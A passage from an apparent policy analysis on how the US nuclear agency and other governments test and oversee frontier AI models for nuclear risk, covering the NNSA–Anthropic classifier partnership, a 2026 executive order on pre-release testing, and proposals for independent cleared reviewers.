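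In this work the company shares its own secrets with the government, whereas the NNSA used its list to share government knowledge with the company. The institutes' published work with Anthropic is mostly about model capabilities and safeguards, so it is hard to tell how much the institutes influence the choice of CBRN scenarios. AISI's contribution to Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes tests of cyber capabilities and of the model's own behaviour.

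A White House executive order in June 2026 added another layer of testing by asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. That would fix the timing problem in the NNSA's pilot if companies take part. But according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the framework that the administration finalised by early August was still confidential in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a company participated. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that the company had submitted its Astra model.

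Secrecy is well justified for nuclear test questions, but much less so for the general standard that a company has to meet. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to release the framework.

### A partner without a regulator's powers

The NNSA can advise Anthropic, but their partnership doesn't let the agency order a test, delay a release or impose a fine. The government can also withdraw from the partnership for reasons unrelated to nuclear risk. In late February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) describes the Pentagon's related decision to apply that label as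 unprecedented and reports that it could force other government contractors to stop using Claude.

An NNSA spokesperson then said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). As of late 2026, neither side appears to have announced what the review meant for the nuclear work. Anthropic could keep running the classifier without the agency, but would have no way to learn that the list had become outdated.

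The US government has compulsory powers over AI companies, but they weren't designed for this purpose. Ten days after the June order made testing voluntary, the administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply, and said that the security concern didn't justify the order. The power to shut off a model is useful in an emergency, but it doesn't give officials a routine way to demand and challenge a company's nuclear risk assessment.

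The EU's AI Office has the clearest powers to demand such an assessment, but it doesn't hold nuclear weapons secrets, and the agency that does lacks those powers. France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons, and like other nuclear states it keeps what it knows secret. The Commission's contractors will probably have to base the nuclear part of their risk model on public information, or on a government's conclusion that they can't check.

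Voluntary cooperation also has advantages. A company may show a partner a weakness that it would hide from a body that could fine it, and the NNSA could start work without waiting for a law. For a risk that the company can't assess alone, cooperation was clearly better than doing nothing. It becomes a problem when the company presents the partnership as independent evidence that its model is safe.

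### How outsiders could check more

The NNSA is not a fully independent judge, because it and Anthropic both benefit if the nuclear classifier looks successful. Its parent department also works with Anthropic on using AI for science. In *Genesis Mission partnership*, Anthropic lists the classifier among their past projects and says it hopes to expand the relationship.

Outsiders also struggle to check results that depend on a developer's internal testing systems, a problem that declassifying the nuclear results would not solve. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the system card's strongest benchmark results, partly for this reason.

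Giving some company staff security clearances would help with a different problem. OpenAI researchers with clearances advise the US national laboratories on AI safety and review proposed uses of the company's models, including in nuclear security work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. At Anthropic, a few cleared employees could learn why an indicator matters and apply that reasoning to new cases, but they couldn't explain it to uncleared colleagues or the public.

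A second cleared team that had no part in building the classifier could check it by writing its own prompts, including disguised ones, and testing whether the shareable list misses conversations that someone with classified knowledge would identify. The team could come from another US laboratory or from Britain, which already exchanges nuclear weapons information with the United States under a 1958 agreement. It could then publish whether it agreed with the NNSA, without giving its reasons.

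The NNSA could also publish facts that reveal nothing about weapons, such as which model it tested, when, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the company acted on its advice. Testing new models quickly enough may become easier. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that the NNSA has approved its first cloud system for secret and restricted data. The agency's head, Brandon Williams, said the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI.

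Anthropic hopes that other areas of national security will copy the partnership. Nuclear weapons are probably the easiest case, because one agency holds most of the relevant knowledge and few people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous details. In biology, vaccine researchers ask questions close to those an attacker would ask, and no single agency knows where to draw the line between them. Anthropic had to block almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, so even a very good list of indicators would leave many more hard cases than the nuclear classifier handles.
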